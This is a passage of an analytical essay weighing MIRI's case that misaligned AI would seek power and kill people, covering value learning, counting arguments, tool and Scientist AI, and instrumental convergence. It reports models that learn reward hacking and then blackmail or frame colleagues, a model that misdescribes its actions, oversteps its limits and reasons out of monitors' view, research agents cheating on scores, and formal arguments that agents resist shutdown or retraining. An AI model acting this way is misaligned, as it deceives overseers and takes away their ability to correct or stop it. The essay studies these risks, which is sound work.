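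Grace adds that an AI's values don't have to match anyone's exactly, since people's values differ too. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that an AI with all of them except, for example, a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that this is like calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators almost never do. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI had learned faces by 2022 might act on them better than she does.

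Her comparison fits an AI that imitates typical human choices better than one that searches for the best possible outcome. An image generator trained on photographs produces ordinary faces, but a program that searches for the image a face detector rates highest can end up with a meaningless pattern. Grace makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' values, because such a system could have almost any values.

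Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has criticised the comparison with evolution, disputes Bensinger's claim that machine learning produces something like randomly sampled plans. In a reply that Bensinger copied into the comments on his MIRI essay, Pope says that training is nothing like picking at random from all the networks that score well. He argues that the data strongly influences how a network generalises, so a network that learns from human writing will pick up some human habits of thought. One commenter answered that such a network would still lack many of the features that human biology and culture give people's plans, and would differ from any person far more than people differ from each other.

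The comparison with evolution also treats two processes as one. Evolution produced the brain's built-in rewards, and children then acquire their goals partly through those rewards. Training an AI may be more like the way children acquire goals. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay didn't find this very comforting, because brains learn partly by predicting what the eyes will see next, yet hardly anyone regards accurate visual prediction as the purpose of life.

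Kraus notes that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, try out test cases and make changes. Human evolution proves that a simple training criterion can produce goals very different from that criterion, but one example can't show how often this happens, especially when people are watching the process and trying to prevent it.

Barnett also argues that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people could evaluate and align an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help align a smarter one, and so on. A critic replied that, by this reasoning, GPT-2 should be able to supervise GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models. The critic added that when researchers tried something similar, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. Each step in a long chain also has to be very reliable. If each of ten steps had an independent 98% chance of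 preserving the intended goals, the whole chain would have only about an 82% chance of preserving them.

How easy it is to judge an AI's work depends on the subject. Five physicists could accept OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof without fully understanding it, because a computer had checked every step. No computer can check a plan to reorganise the economy that way, and the people judging it might have to wait years to see its effects.

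### Understanding a value and holding it

The most important reply to Barnett is that an AI can understand a value without holding it. A hostage negotiator may understand what a kidnapper wants and use that knowledge to defeat him. Bensinger points out that modeling clouds well doesn't require being a cloud. A system that predicts human writing has to learn what people find cruel or fair, because those judgments appear throughout the text. It would learn this whether it went on to follow the judgments or exploit them.

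The reply doesn't fully answer Barnett, because he relies on what models do as well as what they know. GPT-4 usually acted on the values it could describe. MIRI can respond that a weak system has reason to behave well whatever its goals. That is true of a system with long-term plans and a good understanding of its own position, but it doesn't explain well why a model that struggled to plan at all behaved well. Barnett's evidence therefore supports the view that training can produce decent behaviour in systems with little ability to scheme. As models become more able to pretend, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about their goals.

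The optimists have made more progress on choosing a goal. Designers no longer have to list every human value by hand and risk omitting one, such as the desire to avoid boredom, because a language model already has a rich understanding of what people care about. Designers can refer to that understanding when they choose a goal, but they still need to make sure it governs what a powerful system does.

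### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking, the kind of cheating that complicated METR's measurements, is when a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. It matters much more if it changes how the model behaves in other situations.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as by making a program quit before the tests ran. Reinforcement learning soon produced models that cheated almost every time. They then placed these models in unrelated scenarios, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than those that had not.

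When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the bad behavior elsewhere came largely from what the models associated with cheating, not from the cheating itself.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, all four runs with them would score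 higher than the other five only once in 126 times.

The researchers had apparently changed the model's opinion, by every measure they used, without changing how it responded to later training. This is an example of the gap MIRI's argument depends on, between what a model says and what shapes its behaviour. It doesn't show that the model had a secret goal. The experiment also used one fairly old model and an environment built to encourage cheating, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a stronger system.

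Developers can also introduce the problem by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of its training examples contained it. The behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task. A company that trains on millions of examples produced by other AI systems would need very good filters to keep the share below 1%.

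### What developers found in their own models

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond what it was allowed to do without checking first.

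The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it hard to keep a model within its limits while getting it to push through obstacles. Persistence is useful except when the obstacle is a person's instruction, so this is an everyday version of the conflict behind MIRI's shutdown problem.

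OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is encouraging for faults that show up in tests. The training result is discouraging, though, because a newer model from one of the most experienced developers came out worse on honesty and obedience. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and reward the correct behaviour when training future versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In a much more capable model, the same approach might produce honesty or deception that the tests miss.

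Developers have also relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A complicated plan is hard to hide if the model has to write it out. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

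The newsletter Transformer describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Without writing anything down, the model Astra could solve math problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, which was roughly ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers told models to answer one question while writing out reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it.

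OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives some reassurance. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and most of the evasion happened in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

So Astra's measured behaviour improved while its reasoning became harder to check. Good behaviour is a less reliable guide to a model's aims when people can see less of how the model chose it. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can do more of its reasoning internally. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

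Anthropic's "low" misalignment rating for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, is more favourable news, but the company was rating its own product. Even if the rating is accurate, it applies to a model that people can still monitor, retrain and switch off. On MIRI's view, a much stronger system that was waiting for the right moment to act would also get a low rating.

### AI that does alignment research

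Alignment might keep pace with AI if AI could do alignment research. MIRI objects that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

The best evidence on his side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out for up to 48 hours. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

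share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents worked on three to five tests for each fault and tried to maximise the geometric mean of the results, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They therefore could not get a good overall result by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

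The winning methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the reductions could be far from complete. In the runs Chen and colleagues used to find out which parts of their system mattered, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on flattery.

Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison was uneven, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts.

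In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is the most relevant to Barnett's chain of supervision because a weaker model improved a stronger one. However, the two models were very close in ability, and people had already decided what counted as improvement.

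Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be better at evading it.

All ten faults already had tests that could show whether a method worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks without such tests, because people would have to rely on their own flawed judgment and might miss the AI's errors. Checking whether a superhuman system is only pretending to be aligned is one of those tasks. Chen and colleagues' results therefore answer the claim that AI can't usefully help with alignment, but not the claim that people couldn't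 recognise a correct solution to its hardest part.

### Whether "not on track" still holds

As of late 2026, researchers can produce a dangerous form of generalisation in the laboratory, measure it and sometimes prevent it by changing instructions. They can also give some of the work to AI systems that are faster and cheaper than they are. This is a less bleak picture than Bensinger gave in April 2023, when he wrote that people didn't seem to have a much better idea of how to do alignment than they had ten years before.

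But these advances mostly concern faults that somebody can observe. Nobody has shown that they can put a chosen goal into a system cleverer than its testers and verify that it is there. Current models show encouraging habits of corrigibility, but developers have no reason to be confident that those habits will survive a large increase in ability. Engadget reports that OpenAI itself says the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. AI's mathematical ability has improved enormously in little more than a year, while one of the main ways of checking a model's reasoning has become less reliable.

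The claim therefore still holds, though with less certainty than Bensinger expressed. It depends on whether alignment research keeps pace with AI capabilities, and automation could speed up alignment research as suddenly as it has sped up mathematics. Automation will help less if the remaining alignment problems have no checkable answer.

Success in a blind test would count heavily against the claim. One group of researchers would train highly capable models and secretly give some of them unintended goals. A second group would then have to identify those models without knowing how the goals got there. If the second group made no mistakes in 300 trials, they could be about 95% confident that their error rate was below 1%. To be as confident that it was below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. They would also need evidence that accidental goals are as easy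 to find as planted ones.

The method would then have to keep working on each new generation of models, including after long reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through such training. Developers would also need to show that models still accept correction when they have a good reason to resist and appear able to do so.

MIRI could still object that no safe experiment gives an AI a real opportunity to take over. If that makes every possible test inadequate, only a theory could overturn the claim, and people would have to trust the theory before they could check it on an AI that had such an opportunity. If AI instead becomes dangerous gradually, a long record of correct predictions about each new generation should be enough to show that developers are on track to aim AI at intended goals.

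## Checking whether scientific work requires goal-pursuing systems

The third claim would be much less frightening if an AI could design medicines and power stations without pursuing goals, because an AI without goals can't have unintended ones. The short argument assumes that people won't get their science from such an AI. Its supporters defend this assumption in two ways. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks select for systems that pursue goals. Bensinger prefers to say that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever kind of system produces them.

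People could avoid the problem by building an AI that only answers questions, provided the problem comes from the AI's goals. If it comes from the plans instead, that AI would become dangerous as soon as somebody followed its advice.

### Why long tasks might select for goals

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is MIRI's example of a goal-directed system. It always tries to win but constantly changes its methods, so an opponent who blocks one attack soon faces another. MIRI thinks that anything able to finish long tasks in a surprising world needs the same combination of a fixed aim and flexible methods. It concludes that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. On this view, it was no coincidence that early versions of ChatGPT didn't seem to pursue goals and also couldn't manage a large engineering project. OpenAI's o1, a later model that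 reasoned at length before answering, was both better at planning and more tenacious.

But Stockfish is relentless only on the board. It does nothing to stop its opponent from closing the laptop, because it represents only chess positions. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that an AI able to reason about the physical world would not be limited in this way. Even if it only wanted its own mind to be in a certain state, it would have reason to care about its hardware and anything that might damage it. That is true if it wants the state to last. A system can also understand the wider world and have a goal that ends with the job, just as a surveyor knows there is a town beyond the building site but goes home once she has measured the site.

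Bensinger also argues that thinking has to be strategic. The world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a scientist must keep choosing which details matter and which questions to pursue. He infers that an AI good at science must steer its own thoughts towards useful results, and that developers would then struggle to stop it from steering events in the outside world. Stockfish, the clearest example of a goal-directed machine, is a partial counterexample. It is extremely selective about which moves it examines, and this has never led it to interfere with anything beyond chess. Supporters can answer that it has no information about anything beyond chess, and Stockfish therefore does not test the inference.

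He adds that evolution produced scientific ability through goal pursuit. It selected our ancestors for things like avoiding poisonous berries and winning powerful allies, and the resulting goal-pursuing brains turned out to be capable of physics. But this is a single case, and animals had to pursue food and safety long before any of them did physics, whereas software doesn't have to feed itself.

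Commercial demand is a more convincing reason to expect goal-directed AI. As Grace explains, an AI without goals might do almost the same thinking, but a person would have to work out what the objective required and ask for each piece. Customers will pay to have that work done for them. However, they may not want the most single-minded system. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If a strongly goal-directed AI does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, its owners will suffer small versions of that damage and have a reason to buy a less goal-directed one. Grace expects the market to produce more goal-directedness than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but not necessarily a very high degree of it.

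Supporters also use *coherence arguments*, which show that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap he likes. Someone can sell him a cherry for his apple, a banana for the cherry and an apple for the banana. He then has his apple back and is three pence poorer. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences avoid this fault and a few others will act as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest

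expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

Bensinger concludes that AI would become more consistently goal-directed over time because training programs and self-modifying AI systems have an incentive to remove inconsistencies.

The theorem doesn't restrict what the utilities can be about. A machine that only prints the letter A is coherent if it gives a utility of 1 to printing A and 0 to everything else, so a system can be coherent and have no ambitions. Correcting an inconsistency can also fail to make a system more coherent. In an example from Grace, an AI prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges as sometimes better and sometimes worse than pears, so it decides that the two are equal. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and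 pears to apples, so it is as incoherent as before. Grace suspects that useless corrections like this are rarer than useful ones, but she doesn't know.

### A plan picked at random

Bensinger's own argument for the danger begins with a thought experiment in his MIRI essay. He imagines taking every plan that anyone could write down, keeping only those that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer), and pressing a button that carries out one of them at random. He thinks this would very probably kill everyone. The task is so hard that a successful plan will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats.

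"At random" needs explaining, because there are infinitely many possible plans and nobody can give them all an equal chance. Bensinger weights plans by their length in some existing formal language, such as a programming language. The usual way to do this is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

A plan that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight, and one that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth.

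It is unclear whether this weighting favours disaster. If a plan would succeed without seizing any power stations, adding that step only makes it longer and therefore less likely to be picked. But a requirement to leave people unharmed also makes a plan longer. The shortest successful plan might be to build a powerful optimiser and tell it to invent emulation, which is short because it leaves out everything people would want to add. There can also be 1,024 times as many plans that are ten bits longer, which would cancel the penalty for their length. The net effect depends on what the successful plans contain. Bensinger writes that the vast majority are dangerous, but this is an intuition, and nobody has calculated the proportion.

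The choice of language also affects how much weight each plan gets. Switching languages can change a plan's length by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but a 1,000-bit translator could change the relative weights of two plans by a factor with about 300 digits. Supporters can reply that safe plans would get the most weight only if somebody built the idea of safety into the language, and no ordinary programming language has a short command for "leave people unharmed". This reply is good for programming languages but weaker for a model trained on human writing, which has learned a great deal about what harming people means and may be able to represent it compactly.

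So the argument needs a reason to think that trained AI resembles the random draw. Bensinger says machine learning builds powerful search processes, not "friendly ~humans but in silicon". He thinks human plans are usually safe because they are weak or because they come from brains with complicated machinery that all humans share. An AI won't have that machinery unless somebody reproduces it or invents a safe substitute, and it won't stay weak. He therefore expects its plans to be more like randomly sampled ones than like those of a civilisation of von Neumanns, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

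Given that concession, the thought experiment can't be used to estimate the probability of disaster. It does show that a plan's effectiveness is no reason to think it safe. How dangerous an AI's plans would be depends on what training favours, which the thought experiment doesn't cover.

Bensinger's random-plan argument also applies better to engineering than to science in general, because it is about plans that push the world into a state that is hard to reach. It would apply to instructions for building a molecular machine, but not to a mathematical proof, which doesn't push the world anywhere. A proof drawn at random from all correct proofs of a theorem would probably be ugly and very long, but it would be harmless. Much of the evidence that AI can surpass human scientists consists of proofs, so the argument doesn't apply to a lot of AI's best scientific work.

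### Whether anyone can count plans or goals

Bensinger's thought experiment is one of several *counting arguments*, which are arguments that AI will probably turn out badly because there are more ways to be bad than good. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses another in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. The argument is that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, but only fairly specific goals would lead it to earn high scores honestly, so without further information we should take the possibility of scheming seriously.

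Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers to nearly all the others, so by a counting argument the network should fail on new sums. It learned to add them correctly. Bad solutions do exist, since another team deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training did not produce such networks, even though their weights were often close to those of good networks.

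The mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is to assume that possibilities are equally likely whenever nobody knows of a reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

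- 1/3 if you pick two random points on the edge and join them
- 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle
- 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the line's midpoint.

All three methods are reasonable, and "random" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses one. Goals have the same problem. Dividing them into "safe" and "unsafe" gives a 50% chance of an unsafe goal, while listing every possible unsafe goal separately gives a chance close to 100%.

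Defenders of counting say the parody should count settings of the network's weights, which are what training adjusts, instead of functions. Far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so anyone counting them should expect the network to learn addition. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", since a simple specification leaves more of the details free to vary. An AI that understands its situation could also pass its tests with almost any goal. This repairs the argument, but another commenter asked what counting still contributes once some possibilities are treated as more likely than others. The disagreement is then about which goals training makes likely.

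A defender who replied to the 2026 post came close to conceding this. He thinks a superintelligent network with random weights would have almost no chance of being friendly, but guesses that learning from human data raises the chance to about 20% and later training to perhaps 50%. He made up these numbers as an illustration, and says that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* also accepts that counting provides some evidence, but compares it to predicting what animals look like by counting possible genomes. Most possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, yet natural selection routinely produces animals with legs.

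A small calculation shows how a preference in training can outweigh the numbers. Suppose there are 100 plans that would succeed, of which 99 are harmful and one is safe. If all were equally likely, the chance of harm would be 99%. Now suppose training makes the safe plan 200 times as likely as any particular harmful one. Each harmful plan has a weight of 1, and the safe plan has a weight of 200, so:

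chance of harm = 99 / (99 + 200) = 99/299, or about 33%

This is far below 99%, but still far too high. To get the chance down to 1%, training would have to favour the safe plan by 9,801 to one.

The calculation also assumes that the people scoring the plans can tell the safe one from the others. If nine of the harmful plans look just as safe to them, training will favour those by 200 to one as well. The ten favoured plans then have a combined weight of 2,000, and the other 90 have a combined weight of 90. The harmful share is 1,890 out of 2,090, or about 90%. A strong preference for plans that look safe therefore helps very little if many dangerous plans look safe too. So the debate about counting can't be settled without also considering whether developers can detect bad goals.

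Experiments can measure what training favours in simple cases. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites one in which an AI was trained on a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. This is encouraging, since countless strange goals would also have fitted those games. But the researchers knew which mistake to look for and could safely move the coin.

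Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low number, so they also need evidence that training works against it. As evidence, they say modern networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. That was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, when models reason at length before they answer. They also note that a network's outputs tend to change little when its inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

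Their deeper objection is that an AI has no true goal hidden inside it, only patterns of behaviour that people find convenient to describe as goals. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would find one that fooled the rating program, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the administrators. This is a good warning against assuming that any internal score works like an ambition. But the system is harmless partly because its rating program only recognises features of past plans. A system that could accurately predict the consequences of a new plan would lack that protection. Bensinger can also accept that goals are only descriptions of behaviour, since his definition only requires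 a system to look from the outside as if it has them.

### Getting science without goals

The simplest proposal is *tool AI*, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person. In 2012, Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car. Using a tool is slower, and people have to supervise every step. Bensinger replies in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that text is enough to be dangerous if people carry out instructions they don't understand. He also cites Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want To Be Agent AIs* on why people tend to prefer agents when they are available. Bensinger's point about text is much stronger for a 1,000-step recipe in synthetic biology than for a proof that a computer can check.

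Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of narrow services, each with a limited task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one example. It has been very useful to biologists, who decide for themselves which proteins matter. This approach loses some of the benefit that Bensinger sees in having all the sciences in one mind, and somebody has to combine the results. Bensinger replies that several systems working together can have a goal. If he is right, somebody would have to check what goal the whole collection was pursuing, as well as inspecting each service.

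Another idea is to train a network to make predictions, never let it act, and learn science by studying what is inside it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, called this *microscope AI* in a 2020 survey of 11 proposals for safe advanced AI. People would get only as much science as they could understand, and they would need far better tools for reading networks than they have now. Bensinger accepts that this could work in principle, but he doubts that an AI could produce major new insights without doing some optimising internally. If people could read only part of the AI's thinking, it could work out which parts they were reading and use those to send them messages. If they could read all of it, they might not need microscope AI, because they could trust the AI's ordinary answers whenever no dangerous thought had led to them.

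The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025. One part of the system would devise theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions and say how likely each answer was. It would try to understand the world without preferring one future to another. People could use it for research or to block risky actions by other AI systems, but they would have to give up having an AI that acts on its own conclusions. Bensinger's essays predate this proposal, but his claim that good thinking has to be strategic directly challenges it. The system couldn't examine every theory, so something would have to steer it towards the promising ones. The proposal depends on confining that steering to the system's own thinking, which Bensinger expects to be difficult.

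Hubinger's survey also includes a proposal called *STEM AI*, a name Bensinger uses for any AI that is good at science. Hubinger's version is an AI trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it learns as little as possible about people. This removes the knowledge it would need to deceive or manipulate anyone, but not its goals. The restriction has serious drawbacks, because developers would have to do without most human writing, and the AI would be poor at any work that depends on understanding people. Yudkowsky has asked of any system able to invent nanotechnology, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" An AI that knew enough biology and engineering might well infer that somebody had built it. But fooling people takes much more knowledge than knowing they exist, so the proposal could add some safety even if Yudkowsky is right.

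None of these designs would by itself protect people if somebody else built a dangerous agent. The designs would have to be good enough that few people wanted agents, or governments would have to restrict agents, or the safe systems would have to help people defend themselves against the unsafe ones. MIRI's replies are weaker as arguments that such designs are impossible, because they mostly show that taking away an AI's ability to act directly in the world isn't enough, and that developers would need some way to check what the system is doing internally.

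### How much goal-directedness is too much

Grace places systems on a spectrum when she asks how goal-directed an AI must be to cause a disaster. A thermostat is at one end. A thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and a system that renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is much further along. No real computer could reach the far end, because it would have to calculate the best possible action in every situation. Grace calls everything short of that a "pseudo-agent", including humans.

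She thinks many useful systems could be much less goal-directed than humans. One might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent, because none of its rules would lead it to. A system can therefore tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so, and it is taking every opportunity that makes wrong goals so dangerous.

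The best reply is that fixed rules work in a familiar house but not at the frontier of science, where nobody has written the rules yet. Yudkowsky says that inventing nanotechnology would mean finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask. Bensinger adds that any mind looks like a collection of reflexes if you examine small enough parts of it, and that what matters is whether the parts together steer toward a goal. This is a persuasive argument that a system that only follows rules couldn't do original science. But Grace's objection still holds if science requires less goal-directedness than the amount that makes an AI try to take over. Developers could then build systems that fall between the two levels, if they could tell how goal-directed their systems were.

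### What long-running agents have settled

In 2022, Grace described how the world might look if the pressure towards goal-directed AI were weak. Most demand would be for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies that wanted to avoid building agents could easily do so.

By late 2026, developers were running agents for days at a time, including on alignment research, and reportedly used more than 10,000 of them on the Navier-Stokes problem. Demand for systems that can work unsupervised is no longer in doubt. These agents try another approach when the first one fails, so the argument's sixth step, that AI will be goal-directed and adjust to obstacles, is already true in a modest sense. OpenAI's trouble keeping GPT-6.1 Astra within its limits also fits MIRI's prediction that a persistent AI would treat human interference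 as an obstacle.

Companies may build agents because they are convenient, so the popularity of agents doesn't show that science needs them. These agents' goals also may not extend far. An agent that spends two days improving a test score may be pursuing nothing beyond that score, and may have no preference about what happens after the task. Better evidence for the more demanding sense of "goal" would be an agent that kept working towards the same outcome across many unrelated jobs, though nobody had asked for it, and accepted lower scores to get it.

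## Checking whether wrong goals lead to seizing resources

The short argument's fourth claim is that AI with unintended goals that extend beyond its present job will tend to seek control of all resources, almost whatever those goals are. An agent whose only goal is to finish its present job has little use for resources such as the world's power stations. If the claim is right, people can know that a misaligned system is dangerous without knowing its goals. To reach his conclusion, Bensinger must also argue that losing those resources would lead to human deaths.

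### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Omohundro and Bostrom both start from an AI's final goal and ask what would help achieve it. Bales and colleagues illustrate this with an AI whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It will also prove more theorems if it is still running next year, if it becomes better at reasoning, and if nobody retrains it to write poetry. Staying in operation, keeping its goal, gaining ability and acquiring resources would also help an AI whose goal was to produce films or malaria vaccines.

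In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger describes self-preservation as wanting there to be optimisers that share one's goal. An AI could therefore accept its own deletion if a faithful copy were running elsewhere, but it would have reason to resist retraining that left it running with a different goal.

An AI could have reason to pursue some of the four subgoals but not others. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, which would be its own version of the alignment problem. This is a good reason for an AI to be wary of redesigning its own mind, but a weaker reason to refuse extra computers.

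Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a timing objection to the subgoal of keeping one's goals. Rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that changing one's goals is irrational in itself. It seems less convincing when engineers announce on Monday that they will retrain an AI on Tuesday, because on Monday the AI still wants theorems and can foresee that cooperating will mean fewer of them. Even if the objection succeeds, the AI still has a reason to acquire resources.

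Competition for resources is the most direct source of conflict with people. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it. Goals that have nothing to do with humans can conflict with human interests in the same way.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

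Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of final goals and the claim that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the case for existential risk requires.

| Strength of claim | A person and money | An AI and resources |
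|---|---|---|
| The subgoal is useful | Money would help with most of her plans | Resources would help with most final goals |
| Agents will pursue it | She takes a paid job | The AI gathers resources when it can |
| Agents will pursue it to the point of catastrophe | She takes over the whole economy | The AI takes so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future |

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals, and they won't always sacrifice the others for one.

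Bensinger agrees that the weaker claims aren't enough. He needs a stronger one, which he calls *catastrophic instrumental convergence*, that a wide variety of goals would give an agent reason to kill all humans, given the opportunity. But he limits it to goals that don't specifically include human welfare, which excludes Thorstad's main reason for leaving the bank alone. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether developers will manage to make AI value human welfare, which is the short argument's third claim.

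Thorstad's other two reasons are more of a problem for Bensinger. An AI could respect fairness or the rule of law without valuing human survival for its own sake. If it had a firm habit of not taking other people's things, it might be safe even if it didn't care whether those people lived. Bensinger would have to argue that training won't produce such a habit, or that the AI will abandon it when it has enough to gain.

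### A theorem about shutdown

The arguments so far are informal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make them mathematical. They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

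A small example illustrates the main result. An agent can either shut down permanently or choose between three other end states, A, B and C, where it can stay forever. The agent is patient, so it cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. The rewards for all four end states, including shutdown, are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions.

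With *n* end states besides shutdown, the same reasoning gives:

share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown = *n* / (*n* + 1)

With 99 alternatives the share is 99%. The agent avoids shutdown because being off is one outcome and staying on leads to many.

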